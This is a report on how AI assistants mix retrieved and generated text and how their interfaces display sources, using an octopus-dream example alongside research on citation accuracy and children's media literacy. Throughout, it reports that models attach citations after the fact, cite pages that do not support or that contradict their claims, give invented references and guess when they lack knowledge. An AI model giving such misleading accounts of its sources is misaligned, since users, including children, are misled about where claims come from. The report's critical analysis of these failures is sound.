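# Showing users which AI claims come from sources and which the model wrote itself

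## How one answer mixes retrieved and generated text

An answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini can mix text based on web pages fetched seconds earlier, text based on patterns the model learned from a large body of writing during training, and text that combines the two. All of it looks the same on the screen. The difference matters to readers deciding whether to believe a sentence, because they can check a web page but can't inspect what the model learned in the same way. Children and adults with little practice in judging information are the least likely to notice the difference.

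### From question to answer

Retrieval means fetching documents or web pages when a user asks a question, so that the model can draw on them. Not every answer involves it. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page for users, ChatGPT may search on its own when a question would benefit from current information, and users can also tell it to search. When it uses an outside search provider, it typically influences the answer before reading any pages, because it rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries. After looking at the results, it may send more. In OpenAI's example, a researcher's question about the latest cancer drugs aimed at a molecule called CCR8 becomes "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". The query can also include facts that ChatGPT has stored about the user, such as being vegan.

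The system then places text from the fetched pages alongside the question, and the model starts generating, which means producing text word by word, whether or not the system fetched any document. At each step the model computes which word is likely to come next, given the question, the pages and everything it has written so far, and adds a word. The process is the same whether the resulting sentence matches a web page exactly or matches nothing.

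Words that report a source, such as "according to marine biologists", are also generated text, and in many systems so is the bracketed citation number. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this in a small open model from Meta. They measured its tendency to cite by comparing an opening bracket, which starts a citation, with a full stop, which ends the sentence without one, as candidates for the next symbol. Other systems don't rely on the model to add citations. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) describe an experimental system they built that uses ordinary text matching to link each quotation to the passage it came from.

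"Retrieved" and "generated" are poor labels for text on a screen because the model generated all of it. It is more useful to identify what each claim is based on.

### Three hearts and a dream

Suppose a nine-year-old asks an assistant whether octopuses have three hearts and whether they dream. The answer below is invented, but the pages it draws on are real.

> Yes, octopuses have three hearts: two push blood through the gills and one pumps it around the rest of the body. About once an hour while they sleep, their skin spends a minute or so running through the patterns it shows when they are awake. People do most of their dreaming in a similar kind of sleep, so octopuses probably dream too. In other words, they could be doing something similar to dreaming.

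Suppose the assistant searched only for the part about dreaming and fetched two pages. One is *Octopus sleep is surprisingly similar to humans and contains a wake-like stage*, a news item from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST). The other is *The new science of sleep*, a survey of sleep research.

The model generated the sentence about hearts from its training, not from a web page, and the claim happens to be correct. The sentence about skin paraphrases the OIST page.

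The claim that octopuses probably dream is an inference from both pages. OIST compares the octopus's active sleep to REM (rapid eye movement) sleep in mammals, and *The new science of sleep* associates human REM sleep with dreaming. Neither page concludes that octopuses probably dream. The survey even warns against that kind of step: it describes pigeons whose brain activity in REM sleep looks strikingly like that of dreaming people, and adds that this does not prove pigeons dream. The octopus sentence is a synthesized claim, meaning one that no single source states and that the model composed from several sources or from what it learned in training. (The hearts sentence is not one. Plenty of books state it; the assistant just didn't fetch any.)

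The last sentence is copied word for word from the OIST page, but it may be the most misleading of the four. On that page, it sums up one of several possible explanations, that the animals are reliving waking experiences such as a hunt. They might instead be practising their camouflage or maintaining their pigment cells, and the senior scientist, Sam Reiter, says the team does not know which explanation is right, if any. The underlying paper, *Wake-like skin patterning and neural activity during octopus sleep* (Pophale, Shimizu and colleagues, 2023), suggests that the animals may be refining their control of skin patterns or reactivating the brain activity of waking life, and makes no claim about dreaming. In the invented answer, "in other words" now refers to the model's own inference, which gives the copied sentence a different meaning.

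Worledge and colleagues name four kinds of answer according to how far they depart from their sources. A quoted answer takes its claims word for word, marks them clearly and keeps their original sense. In a paraphrased answer, each sentence carries exactly the same information as the passage it cites. An entailed answer may drop details and skip steps of reasoning, but it adds nothing. An abstractive answer may also contain claims with no citation. The copied octopus sentence doesn't qualify as a quotation because it has no quotation marks and has lost its context. An entailed version of the dream sentence would have stopped at something like "octopuses have a kind of sleep that resembles the kind in which people do most of their dreaming".

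As answers moved from quotation towards free rewording, human evaluators in their tests took up to three times as long to check cited information. In the octopus example, a reader can find the copied sentence in seconds by searching the OIST page. To check the dream sentence, the reader must read two pages and judge whether the inference connecting them holds. The hearts sentence has no source page to check.

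### Whether anyone could tell from the outside

Even an expert reader would struggle to tell retrieved sentences from generated ones by eye. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that when a fetched page overlaps with the training data, the model can produce the same text by reading or by recalling, and nothing in the output shows which happened. They gave nine open models Wikipedia passages, half of them old enough to be in the training data and half they took to be absent from it, and looked for signals that distinguished the two groups. Standard measures of how predictable the text was scored 0.55 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Comparing the models' internal activity with and without the passage scored 0.71 to 0.95.

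This method does not yet solve the problem. It detects whether a passage was probably in the training data, but Yu and colleagues say it cannot certify which source a particular answer used. The split between present and absent passages is also open to doubt, because the "absent" passages date from after February 2018 and the models, which came out years later, may have been trained on them. The method also requires access to a model's internal activity, which no child has.

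A user can ask the model whether its answer came from a source or from its own knowledge. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Context or Knowledge* by giving four open models a one-sentence document and a question such as what the capital of France is. When the document named Paris, the models answered "Paris" and reported the document as their source. When the document was about melting snow, they gave the same answer but reported their own knowledge as the source.

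The researchers then swapped the document for a different one after a model had answered but before they asked it about the source. The model's report never changed, even though the model could quote the new document. Next they left the document alone and replaced the internal state the model had built up while processing the question and answer with the state from a run with a different document. This time the report matched the replacement state in every case they counted, although the text of the question, answer and document stayed the same.

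This is mildly encouraging, because the model's report of its source draws on a trace of how it handled the question and is more than a guess made by comparing the answer with an available page. But when a child asks "where did you get that?", the reply is still generated text. Afendulev and colleagues kept only the runs in which the model had initially given the expected answer and source report, and they do not claim that such reports are accurate in general.

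The wording of a question can affect whether a model answers from supplied text or from memory. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on cases where a supplied statement contradicted what the model had learned. Changing only the phrasing could shift how much a model relied on memory by up to 80 percentage points. Two people could therefore ask the same thing in different words and get one answer based on the supplied text and another based on the model's memory.

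### Origin, truth and confidence

Users tend to confuse where a claim came from, whether it is true, and how confident the system is. These differ in the octopus answer, where the best-established sentence has no source page and the copied sentence has an exact source but expresses a guess.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test of whether a system's sentence can be attributed to a source. The system must supply the source along with the sentence, and a typical listener must accept the statement "According to this source," followed by the sentence. In the paper's example, the source is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album. The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" passes because his age can be calculated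 from the two dates, although the paragraph never mentions it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately exclude the source's accuracy from the test, so a sentence copied from an inaccurate page also passes.

The sentence about hearts is true, but it fails this test because the assistant supplied no source. "According to these pages, octopuses probably dream" fails because the pages don't support a claim that strong. Even if a sentence passes, the model may not have used the page, since it can recall a fact and then attach a document that happens to support it. Van Dort and Heuss call this a correct but unfaithful citation.

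Confidence is harder to see than either origin or truth. The model generated the "probably" in the dream sentence, like the rest of the words, and the pages gave no grounds for it. A model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, but assistants seldom show these numbers, which measure how likely a wording is, not how likely a fact is. The user sees only the tone, and Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that answers from these systems are often fluent and convincing even when wrong.

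A provenance cue is anything in the interface or wording that shows the user where a claim came from, such as a link, a footnote number, quotation marks or a phrase like "scientists in Okinawa found". The octopus answer has none, though a redesigned one could mark each sentence differently. Labels that mark a whole text or image as AI-made do not show where a single claim came from. Teenagers in Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* (2026) had noticed labels of this kind under TikTok videos.

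### The people reading the answer

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, defines media literacy in *Children's Media Use and Attitudes* (2026) as the ability to "use, understand and create media" in a variety of contexts. For AI answers, understanding matters most, and it includes judging where information comes from. People may struggle with this because they don't know what a source is, lack the skill to check one, or don't have the time.

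Children may not know that an AI answer can mix retrieved text with text the model generated. In the UK 56% of 8- to 17-year-olds use AI, according to Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), and few of the children interviewed for it questioned AI's accuracy. The 17 interviews are too few to give proportions, but they show how children think AI works. Bailey, 11, was not sure how ChatGPT works. Arjun, 14, thought that AI tools scan the whole internet in seconds and compile it into one answer. That is a fair description of retrieval, but it leaves out sentences that the model recalled or worked out. Angus, 13, trusted Google's AI summaries because a multibillion-dollar company would not put its reputation at risk. Considering the company's reputation is sensible, but it is not a way to check any particular sentence. Most of the children accepted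 AI answers without checking sources, and Ofcom notes that they generally treated ordinary search results the same way.

Many children also hear AI answers read aloud, and a spoken answer can't show footnotes. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Safer Internet Day 2026 Exec summary* (2026) reports that 69% of 8- to 17-year-olds use voice assistants such as Alexa or Siri at least once a week.

Adults with limited media literacy usually know that information comes from somewhere, but they may lack the skill to tell a research institute's news item from the scientific paper behind it, or to notice how much the word "could" weakens a claim. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) describes rapid adoption of AI tools among UK adults, so more of these adults are likely to need this skill. van Dort and Heuss argue that the promise of checkable answers matters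 most to people who use AI as a main source of information and cannot assess the documents themselves. If so, these people get the least help from a link to a source.

People who read with difficulty, or in a second language, may have the idea of checking and the skill to do it, but not the time. The octopus answer is four sentences long, while the OIST page runs to many paragraphs and the paper behind it describes bouts of sleep as "homeostatically regulated". The threefold difference in checking time is presumably larger for slow readers. These groups overlap, and a nine-year-old may lack the idea, the skill and the time.

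### Trust, reliance and verification

Researchers have used different measures to test whether provenance cues help. Trust is how far a user says or feels an answer can be believed. Reliance is whether the user adopts the answer, and overreliance is adopting a wrong one. Verification is checking a claim by opening its source or looking elsewhere. A child who rated the octopus answer nine out of ten, wrote in her homework that octopuses dream, and never opened a page would show high trust, overreliance and no verification.

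Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, measured trust by asking people to rate each answer from 1 to 10. They counted a citation as checked when someone moved the mouse over its number, which revealed the web address. This is a weak measure of checking, because the person may not have read any of the page. They based the design on a theory that trusting someone means giving up the urge to monitor them, so more checking should go with less trust. They also warn that, in earlier studies, higher trust did not necessarily lead to more reliance.

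Kim and colleagues focused on reliance. People answered factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant, and the researchers recorded whether each person's final answer matched the assistant's. Agreement is an imperfect measure of reliance, because someone who already knows the answer will agree with the assistant without relying on it. To limit this, the researchers used only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly. Even so, a person who ignores the assistant and flips a coin will agree with it half the time. The researchers separately recorded clicks on sources and people's confidence in their own final answers.

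Hover and click counts don't include checking that happens away from the answer, such as when a child looks up octopus hearts in a library book.

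## Tests of whether citations are true

A label showing where a claim came from is useful only if it is accurate, so the system has to keep track of which page supports which sentence. Some researchers test citations by checking whether the cited page supports the sentence. Others try to find out whether the model used the page at all, which is much harder.

Checking whether cited pages support their sentences gives two measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. Citation coverage is the share of sentences needing support that get full support from their citations. For example, an answer might have five factual sentences, four of them with one citation each, and three of the four cited pages might fully support their sentence. Precision is then 3/4 and coverage is 3/5. Deleting the bad citation raises precision to 3/3 but leaves coverage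 at 3/5, so a system can get perfect precision by citing rarely. The octopus answer has no citations, so its coverage is zero and its precision is undefined.

A citation is faithful if the model used the cited document to produce the claim, rather than attaching it afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) set three conditions for this in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*: the document must be among those the system retrieved, it must support the statement, and it must have had a causal effect on the statement. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents before answering.) In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. One document states this, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that learned the answer in training might cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", and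 anyone who opens that document will spot the mistake. But if the model cites the document about the capital, nobody can tell by reading it whether the model used it.

### How often the cited page supports the claim

The best measurements are of Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that 11% of individual claims in these summaries were unsupported.

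Over 40 days in March and April 2026, researchers ran 55,393 trending searches through an automated browser and collected 7,583 Overviews. Searches phrased as questions produced an Overview 65% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split each Overview into individual claims, about 13 on average, and compared each claim with the full text of the pages the Overview cited.

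Of 98,020 claims, the pages directly supported 84.6% and supported another 4.4% in vaguer terms. The remaining 11.0% breaks down as follows:

- For 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim. One Overview said that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on AXS, a seller that none of its pages named.
- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One Overview said the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while its own source said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
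- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

Two people checked 100 of these labels, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. In both errors, the model had labeled a claim as better supported than it was. The larger uncertainty comes from social media and video pages, which the researchers' software skipped. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also count unfairly against Google, because the numbers on a forecast page had often changed by the time the software saved it. But the model missed roughly one fact in six when it split up the Overviews, and those facts never got a label.

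*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for health questions. In September 2026, the researchers put 3,611 questions from a medical benchmark to Google and used HallOumi, a small claim-checking model, to compare each cited statement with its pages. HallOumi classified 47.1% of the statements it could check as supported. It was stricter than human checkers, and after correcting for this the researchers estimated that 56.7% had support, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the Overview included advice to keep the child awake, which appeared on none of the cited pages.

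Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. Counting these as failures and excluding statements whose cited pages the researchers could not read gives coverage of roughly 40%.

Xu and colleagues found that the pages supported 94.8% of health claims, which is evidence against the idea that Google handles medicine badly and sport well, but that figure comes from only 74 Overviews. The questions also differed, because Xu and colleagues used popular searches, half of them about sport, while the medical questions averaged 44 words and sometimes included several turns of conversation. Agnoli and colleagues also note that the checking models differed.

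The studies also differed in what counted as support. Xu and colleagues accepted it from any page cited anywhere in the Overview, whereas Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the pages attached to the particular statement. If Google puts the right page beside the wrong sentence, the claim passes in the first study but fails in the second. A user who clicks the link next to a sentence is doing the stricter check, so the 11% figure probably makes the citations look more reliable than that user will find them.

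Published figures differ partly because researchers count different things. Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, reported that about half of Overviews contained facts their cited sources did not support. This is far higher than the 11% rate for individual claims, but an Overview with 13 claims has 13 chances to include an unsupported one. In Xu and colleagues' data, 41.9% of Overviews had support for every claim and about 58% had at least one unsupported claim, which is close to Oumi's result.

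Oumi's tests also suggest that answers can become more accurate while their links support them less well. According to The Decoder, accuracy improved from Google's Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, but the share of correct answers not fully backed up by their links rose from 37% to 56%. TechRepublic's *Google AI Overviews* reports Google's objection that the benchmark Oumi used, which OpenAI developed, contains errors. Such errors would mainly affect the accuracy score, because the benchmark's answer key determines which answers count as correct but not whether a linked page backs up a statement.

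### Pages that systems visit and leave out

A system can also read a page and never mention it. Logs of about 14,000 real answers from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity search systems in March and April 2025 allow a rough estimate of how often this happens. The logs come from LMArena, which collects pairs of answers to the same question from different AI models. The number of pages a system left out is the number of relevant pages in its log minus the number it cited.

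For a typical question about current affairs, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar models each left about three relevant pages uncited. OpenAI's GPT-4o models left almost none uncited, but their logs probably list only the pages they cited. About 7% of GPT-4o's citations pointed to pages missing from its logs, so either the logs are incomplete or the model cited those pages from its training. Gemini gave no citation in 92% of its answers, and in 34% its log showed no search, even with search turned on. Across the three companies, 30% of answers had no citations, rising to 44% for questions about education.

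These systems are old now, and the answers came through developers' interfaces, which may show fewer links than the consumer apps. Every Overview that Xu and colleagues collected in 2026 had at least one citation. However, Agnoli and colleagues found no citations in 9.4% of their health Overviews, and in 17.6% of those answering the riskiest questions. Long questions accounted for much of this, and the overall share fell from 9.4% to 5.8% among short, single questions.

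A page in a log may also have contributed nothing to the answer. The number of uncited pages therefore shows how much of its search a system discloses, but it is weak evidence of which pages influenced the text.

### Whether the model used the page

The health questions came with marking criteria written by physicians. On these criteria, Overviews without citations scored 40.4% for accuracy and completeness, and Overviews with citations scored 39.2%. Overviews with better-supported statements didn't score higher either. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer largely from its training and find pages that fit afterwards. The web pages might also be out of date or disagree with medical consensus, and their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

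Wallat and colleagues designed a test for this kind of citation, which they call post-rationalization. They used Command R+, a large model that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents, and real questions that Wikipedia can answer. The test works like this:

1. The model receives a question and five Wikipedia passages, and generates an answer with citations.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and paste it onto the end of a different passage.
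3. They ask the question again with the altered passage included.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered passage for that phrase.

The pasted phrase is only a few words long and adds no facts, so it shouldn't attract a citation if the model cites a passage because it took the fact from there. It might well attract one if the model settles on an answer first and then looks for matching words.

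The model's wording can change between runs, so the researchers kept only the 63% to 70% of cases where the original phrase came back. When they had altered a random passage, the model cited it in 12% of these cases. The rate was 57% when the altered passage was one the model had judged relevant but hadn't cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

The paper describes this result as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized. That figure is how often a single model cited a baited passage in the condition where the bait worked best, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the citations in ordinary answers are unfaithful.

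The test also lacked a control, because the researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited those passages without the pasted words. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with this control on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table gives their results on the question set Wallat and colleagues used.

| Where the words were pasted | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference |
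|---|---|---|---|
| A fetched passage the answer had not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 points |
| A passage from an unrelated question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 points |
| A passage already cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |

The control has to be zero for a passage that was fetched but not cited. Deleting the pasted words restores the original input, and the researchers had set the model to always pick the most likely next word, so it repeats its original answer, which didn't cite that passage.

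The 84.1% figure is meaningless because the researchers chose passages the model already cited, and without the pasted words it cited every one. When they counted only citations beside the matching sentence, the pasted words had an effect of 11 to 20 points, depending on the dataset, but only one of the four datasets had enough cases for a reliable estimate.

The basic finding still holds. On three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, the citation went to the pasted words in 9% to 15% of cases, which Khan and Bhuyan summarize as roughly one in seven. On a fourth set, based on other web text, the rate was 2.9%. They can't say whether the type of page or the longer answers explain the drop, and they warn against quoting a figure from one dataset as a property of a model.

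The 57% is harder to explain. The missing control can't have inflated it, because the control is zero in that condition. Part of the gap could come from the filter, since Khan and Bhuyan scored every case, while Wallat and colleagues dropped those where the phrase didn't return. With nothing pasted, the phrase returned in 60% to 74% of answers, so a similar filter might raise 14% to about 23%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the model, the instructions or the choice of words to paste. Khan and Bhuyan didn't rerun Command R+, so its rate may really be as high as 57%.

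In one of their cases, adding four words to a passage changed which source the model cited. Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" onto the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the passage about Ledger was still there.

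Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, that citing the cartoon passage could count as following instructions. The model was told to answer only from the passages, and after the paste the claim's words were in that one. Khan and Bhuyan haven't checked by hand how many cases fit this reading. It seems a stretch in the Joker case, since the pasted fragment breaks off before Ledger's role is named.

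The researchers also tested three models that other groups had built from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding it for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web text. The experiment would probably have caught a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement remains possible. Switching off the models' own searching may also have affected the results. Still, the rewards depended on the answer and, for one model, on steps in its search, and did not penalize wrong citations.

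Evidence from inside a model supports the same conclusion. When van Dort and Heuss measured a small model's tendency to start a citation, they ran each question once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other to see which parts switched the citation on or off.

One question, "What is the capital of Uganda?", had the same wording in both runs. Copying the model's internal state at the word "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. That state seems to carry a signal that the same name appears in the document. If the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it, the state at the answer, "Kampala", should have mattered more than it did. When van Dort and Heuss amplified by 20% the parts of the model that promote citing, they recovered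 more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers.

The researchers conclude that the model may choose citations in parallel with writing its answer, using shortcuts such as matching names. This would explain why pasting in four words can move a citation. But they studied one small model, mostly with one document at a time, and didn't trace how it produces its answers, so they haven't shown that the two processes are separate.

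### Asking the model which lines it used

Another option is to ask the model for the exact sentences behind its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, wanted this for journalists who use AI to search police records, where an officer's name may be buried in a 35-page file. They numbered a document's sentences, gave a model the question and the answer, and asked which sentences had contributed to the answer. Then they asked the question again, giving the model only those sentences. If the answer changed, the model had left out something it needed.

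Across five collections of 500 question-and-document pairs each, the chosen sentences reproduced the answer in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. All three models are well behind current ones, which may do better. The experiments by Afendulev and colleagues gave more encouraging results, but they only tested whether models could report if an answer came from the document or from their own knowledge, which is easier than picking out the right sentences.

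Lin and colleagues propose finding an answer's sources by testing the document's sentences instead of relying on the model to report them. Their software, BLIP, searches for a small set of sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer. It tests candidates until removing any one sentence would change the result. Removing sentences one at a time from the full document cost more than 100 times as much as asking the original question. BLIP's shortcuts reduce that to about the cost of the question itself.

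The sentences BLIP finds always pass the test, because BLIP selects them for passing. Passing shows that the model can get the answer from those sentences, but the answer may still be wrong if the document is wrong or the model misreads it the same way twice. The test also doesn't prove that the model used those sentences the first time. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany will say Berlin whichever sentences it sees. The method is more informative for documents like the police files, because the model is unlikely to have learned the officer's name in training.

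### Claims with no page behind them

Some claims have no source to check, like the one about octopus hearts. How far a user can rely on them depends partly on what the model does when it hasn't learned the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes what it calls a hallucination rate for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), its test of factual recall. Of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, this is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or none. The rate measures how often the model guesses when it doesn't know.

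Suppose a model gets 79 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. Its rate is 12 out of the 21 it didn't get right, or 57%. The firm's published scores imply roughly these numbers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, which has the best overall score on the test. The lowest rate is 4%, shared by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort in September, its rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor.

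The model in the example has a rate of 57%, but only about 13% of its answers are wrong (12 of the 91 questions it attempted). The test is also deliberately hard. For the current version, the firm removed questions that had become too easy to tell models apart. A model is much more likely to answer a child's question about octopus hearts correctly, but a user who doesn't know the subject can't tell an easy question from a hard one. A low rate helps here, because a model that usually declines when it can't answer correctly gives the user a visible sign that the question may be hard.

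### What a system can truthfully tell a user

A citation is a claim that a page supports a sentence. Anyone can check it by reading the page, and the system can check it before displaying the link. Automatic checks make mistakes (HallOumi disagreed with human checkers on 19 statements out of 100), but people can find the mistakes and measure how common they are. Exact quotations are the simplest to check.

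"I got this from that page" is a claim about how the model produced its answer. Wallat and colleagues point out that this claim is false by design in systems that generate the answer first and look for supporting pages afterwards. In systems that cite as they generate, it may be true of most citations, but users and developers usually can't tell which ones. A complete search log would support the weaker claim that the system opened the page before answering.

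Whether a citation is true can depend on its wording. The assistant generated the sentence about octopus hearts from training. If it then searched for a page on octopus anatomy and added a link, "I got this from that page" would be false, but "This page says octopuses have three hearts" would be true, and a nine-year-old could check it with some help.

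## How current interfaces show sources

AI assistants usually show a source as a small number, a website's name or an icon. Users have to work out what the mark means and how much of the answer it covers. An assistant could instead put a plain sentence beside each claim, such as "This page says octopuses have three hearts".

In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) compared these marks in nine assistants: ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Hunyuan, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen. In the first week of July 2025, they asked each assistant the same 30 questions about sport, politics, geography, science and literature. The 270 answers contained 1,517 references. One of them sorted the displays by five design choices and settled doubtful cases with the other. The table shows how many assistants used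 each option. Most assistants used several.

| Design choice | Assistants using each option, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Where the references appear | In the text 9, side panel 6, below the answer 5, above it 2 |
| How they fit with the answer | Built into it 7, before it 2, after it 2 |
| What the user opens or sees | Button 6, drop-down list 5, small pop-up label 5, larger pop-up preview 4, card 3 |
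| What the reference shows | Web link 8, icon 7, words 7, number 5 |
| What the user can do | Click 9, point at it for a preview 7, highlight text to quote or cite it 3 |

The assistants have changed since then, but they still use these basic forms, and each one depends on something the reader already knows.

### What a reader has to know

Every Perplexity answer has numbered citations like those in textbooks and Wikipedia, according to Texas State University's *Perplexity Free Trial*, a page for staff and students. A child who has never used footnotes may not realize that a small 2 after a sentence links to a source. Even an experienced reader can't tell from the number what the source is or how many sentences it covers. In a sample instruction for developers, OpenAI tells the model to place citations at the end of a paragraph or, in some cases, within it. If an app following this instruction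 cited the OIST page at the end of the octopus answer, the link would seem to cover the claims about hearts and dreaming as well as the one about skin patterns.

A link labeled with the site's name is more informative, at least to readers who recognize it. AI Design Patterns, a website that reviews interfaces, describes Perplexity labels that show a shortened site name in the text, plus a count such as "+2" if the claim has more sources. It warns that one such label, "sportsbook.fanduel", may confuse people outside the United States. Readers need to know that FanDuel is a betting company to decide whether to believe it about a match.

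The source count can also mislead readers. In the octopus answer, the sentence about skin would have one source and the claim that octopuses probably dream would have two. The dream claim would look like the best supported of the four, although neither of its sources supports it.

Icons take up little space, but readers who don't recognize them learn even less about the source. Android Authority notes that ChatGPT's Sources button shows the icons of the websites behind an answer. A nine-year-old may know YouTube's icon but is unlikely to know a research institute's. Search Engine Roundtable's *Official* (2025) reports that Google decided to turn some of the words in its AI Overviews into links to its own search results. Search Engine Land explains that clicking these underlined words starts a new Google search, while the small link icons lead to outside websites. Many people have learned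 to expect underlined words to lead to more about the claim, so they may click them to find the source and get another page of search results instead.

Google has also made some links clearer. In *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, Budaraju (2026), a Google vice president, announced that more links would appear right beside the text they relate to. On desktop, hovering over one now shows a preview with details such as the site's name or the page's title. Budaraju says people may hesitate to click when they aren't sure where a link leads. ChatGPT has similar desktop previews. Phones have no mouse pointer, so phone users don't get this help.

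Side panels and lists at the end hold more detail, but the reader has to match each page to a sentence. The lists may also include pages that the answer doesn't cite. In ChatGPT, the Sources button opens a list of "cited sources and other relevant links", as OpenAI describes it. Android Authority found code for a similar change in Gemini, which would replace a section labeled "Sources and related content" with a button labeled only "Sources". The button led to a page that still listed both, so the new label was less accurate than the old one. (The code was unreleased, and features found this way don't always reach users.)

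Readers also have to find the panel. In August 2026, ChatGPT sometimes moved its sources button into a three-dot menu, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI Makes The ChatGPT Sources Less Visible* (2026). It was unclear whether this was a test or a permanent change. Readers who don't already expect sources are unlikely to look for them there.

### The quality of the links and a pilot with 12 students

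Ouyang and Narechania also scored the references using CRAAP, a checklist that rates sources on currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, with up to four points for each. ChatGPT and Claude scored highest, with 15.48 out of 20, and Hunyuan scored lowest, with 11.65. The number of references varied more widely. When the researchers repeated the questions, Claude gave exactly ten every time, ChatGPT averaged 9.5 and DeepSeek averaged 2.1.

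The assistants ranked differently on authority, which measures the expertise behind a source. DeepSeek, Qwen and Hunyuan scored highest, but Qwen scored lowest on relevance and accuracy, so an assistant can apparently cite respected sources that do little to answer the question.

The scoring method may explain part of this. When a reference didn't exist or wouldn't open, the researchers gave it the lowest score for relevance and accuracy but judged its authority from the available details. An invented article attributed to a famous journal could therefore score well on authority. Readers who judge a link by its name or icon could also mistake an invented source for an authoritative one.

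To see how people use references, the study had 12 undergraduates try all nine assistants and judge whether the answers were accurate, with no instructions about references. ChatGPT had the highest rates of pointing at references and clicking on them, at only about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, and students often accepted answers, even from Qwen, without looking at a reference.

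These rates are low for people whose task was to judge accuracy. But 12 students are too few to show which design works best, and the paper doesn't define the rates precisely. The 12% could mean that students clicked 12% of the links, which is about one per answer because answers had nearly ten links each, or that they clicked at least one link in 12% of answers. The study also couldn't detect when students read a site's name without moving the mouse to it.

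### Sentences with no mark

Users have to identify sentences with no source by looking for the ones without a link. The help pages for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's web search features don't describe a mark for these sentences.

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to open a cited source, check that it supports the answer, look at its date and use an authoritative source when accuracy matters. This advice is sound but doesn't help with a sentence that has no citation. Anthropic's *Enabling and using web search* says that Claude shows an indicator while it searches, then gives citations, links for further reading and sometimes quotations. The indicator shows that a search happened but not which sentences depend on it.

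Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* directs users to the links and warns that AI responses may include mistakes. The warning applies to every sentence, so it can't help users distinguish sourced claims from those the model wrote itself. In AI Mode, its conversational search, Google sometimes shows web links instead of an answer when its confidence in the answer is too low. This is easy to understand, but it can't mark individual claims within an answer.

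The closest thing to a mark for unsupported sentences was Gemini's "Double-check response" feature. According to Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, part of a collection of interface examples, when the user asked for a check, Gemini searched Google for material related to its statements. It then highlighted each statement in green or orange, or left it plain, depending on how similar it was to what the search found. Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* describes another useful mark, a quotation mark with a link, which appeared when Gemini quoted a web page at length. Both descriptions predate Gemini 4.

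The colors were an improvement on a general warning, but users had to ask for the check, so anyone who already believed the answer would probably never see the colors. Green also meant that Google had found similar content, which doesn't show that the claim came from that content.

A sentence without its own citation can be hard to interpret. The model may have generated it from training, or from a fetched page that it didn't cite. A citation at the end of the paragraph may be meant to cover it. The sentence may also be a remark like "Great question!", which needs no source.

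### Answers with no citations at all

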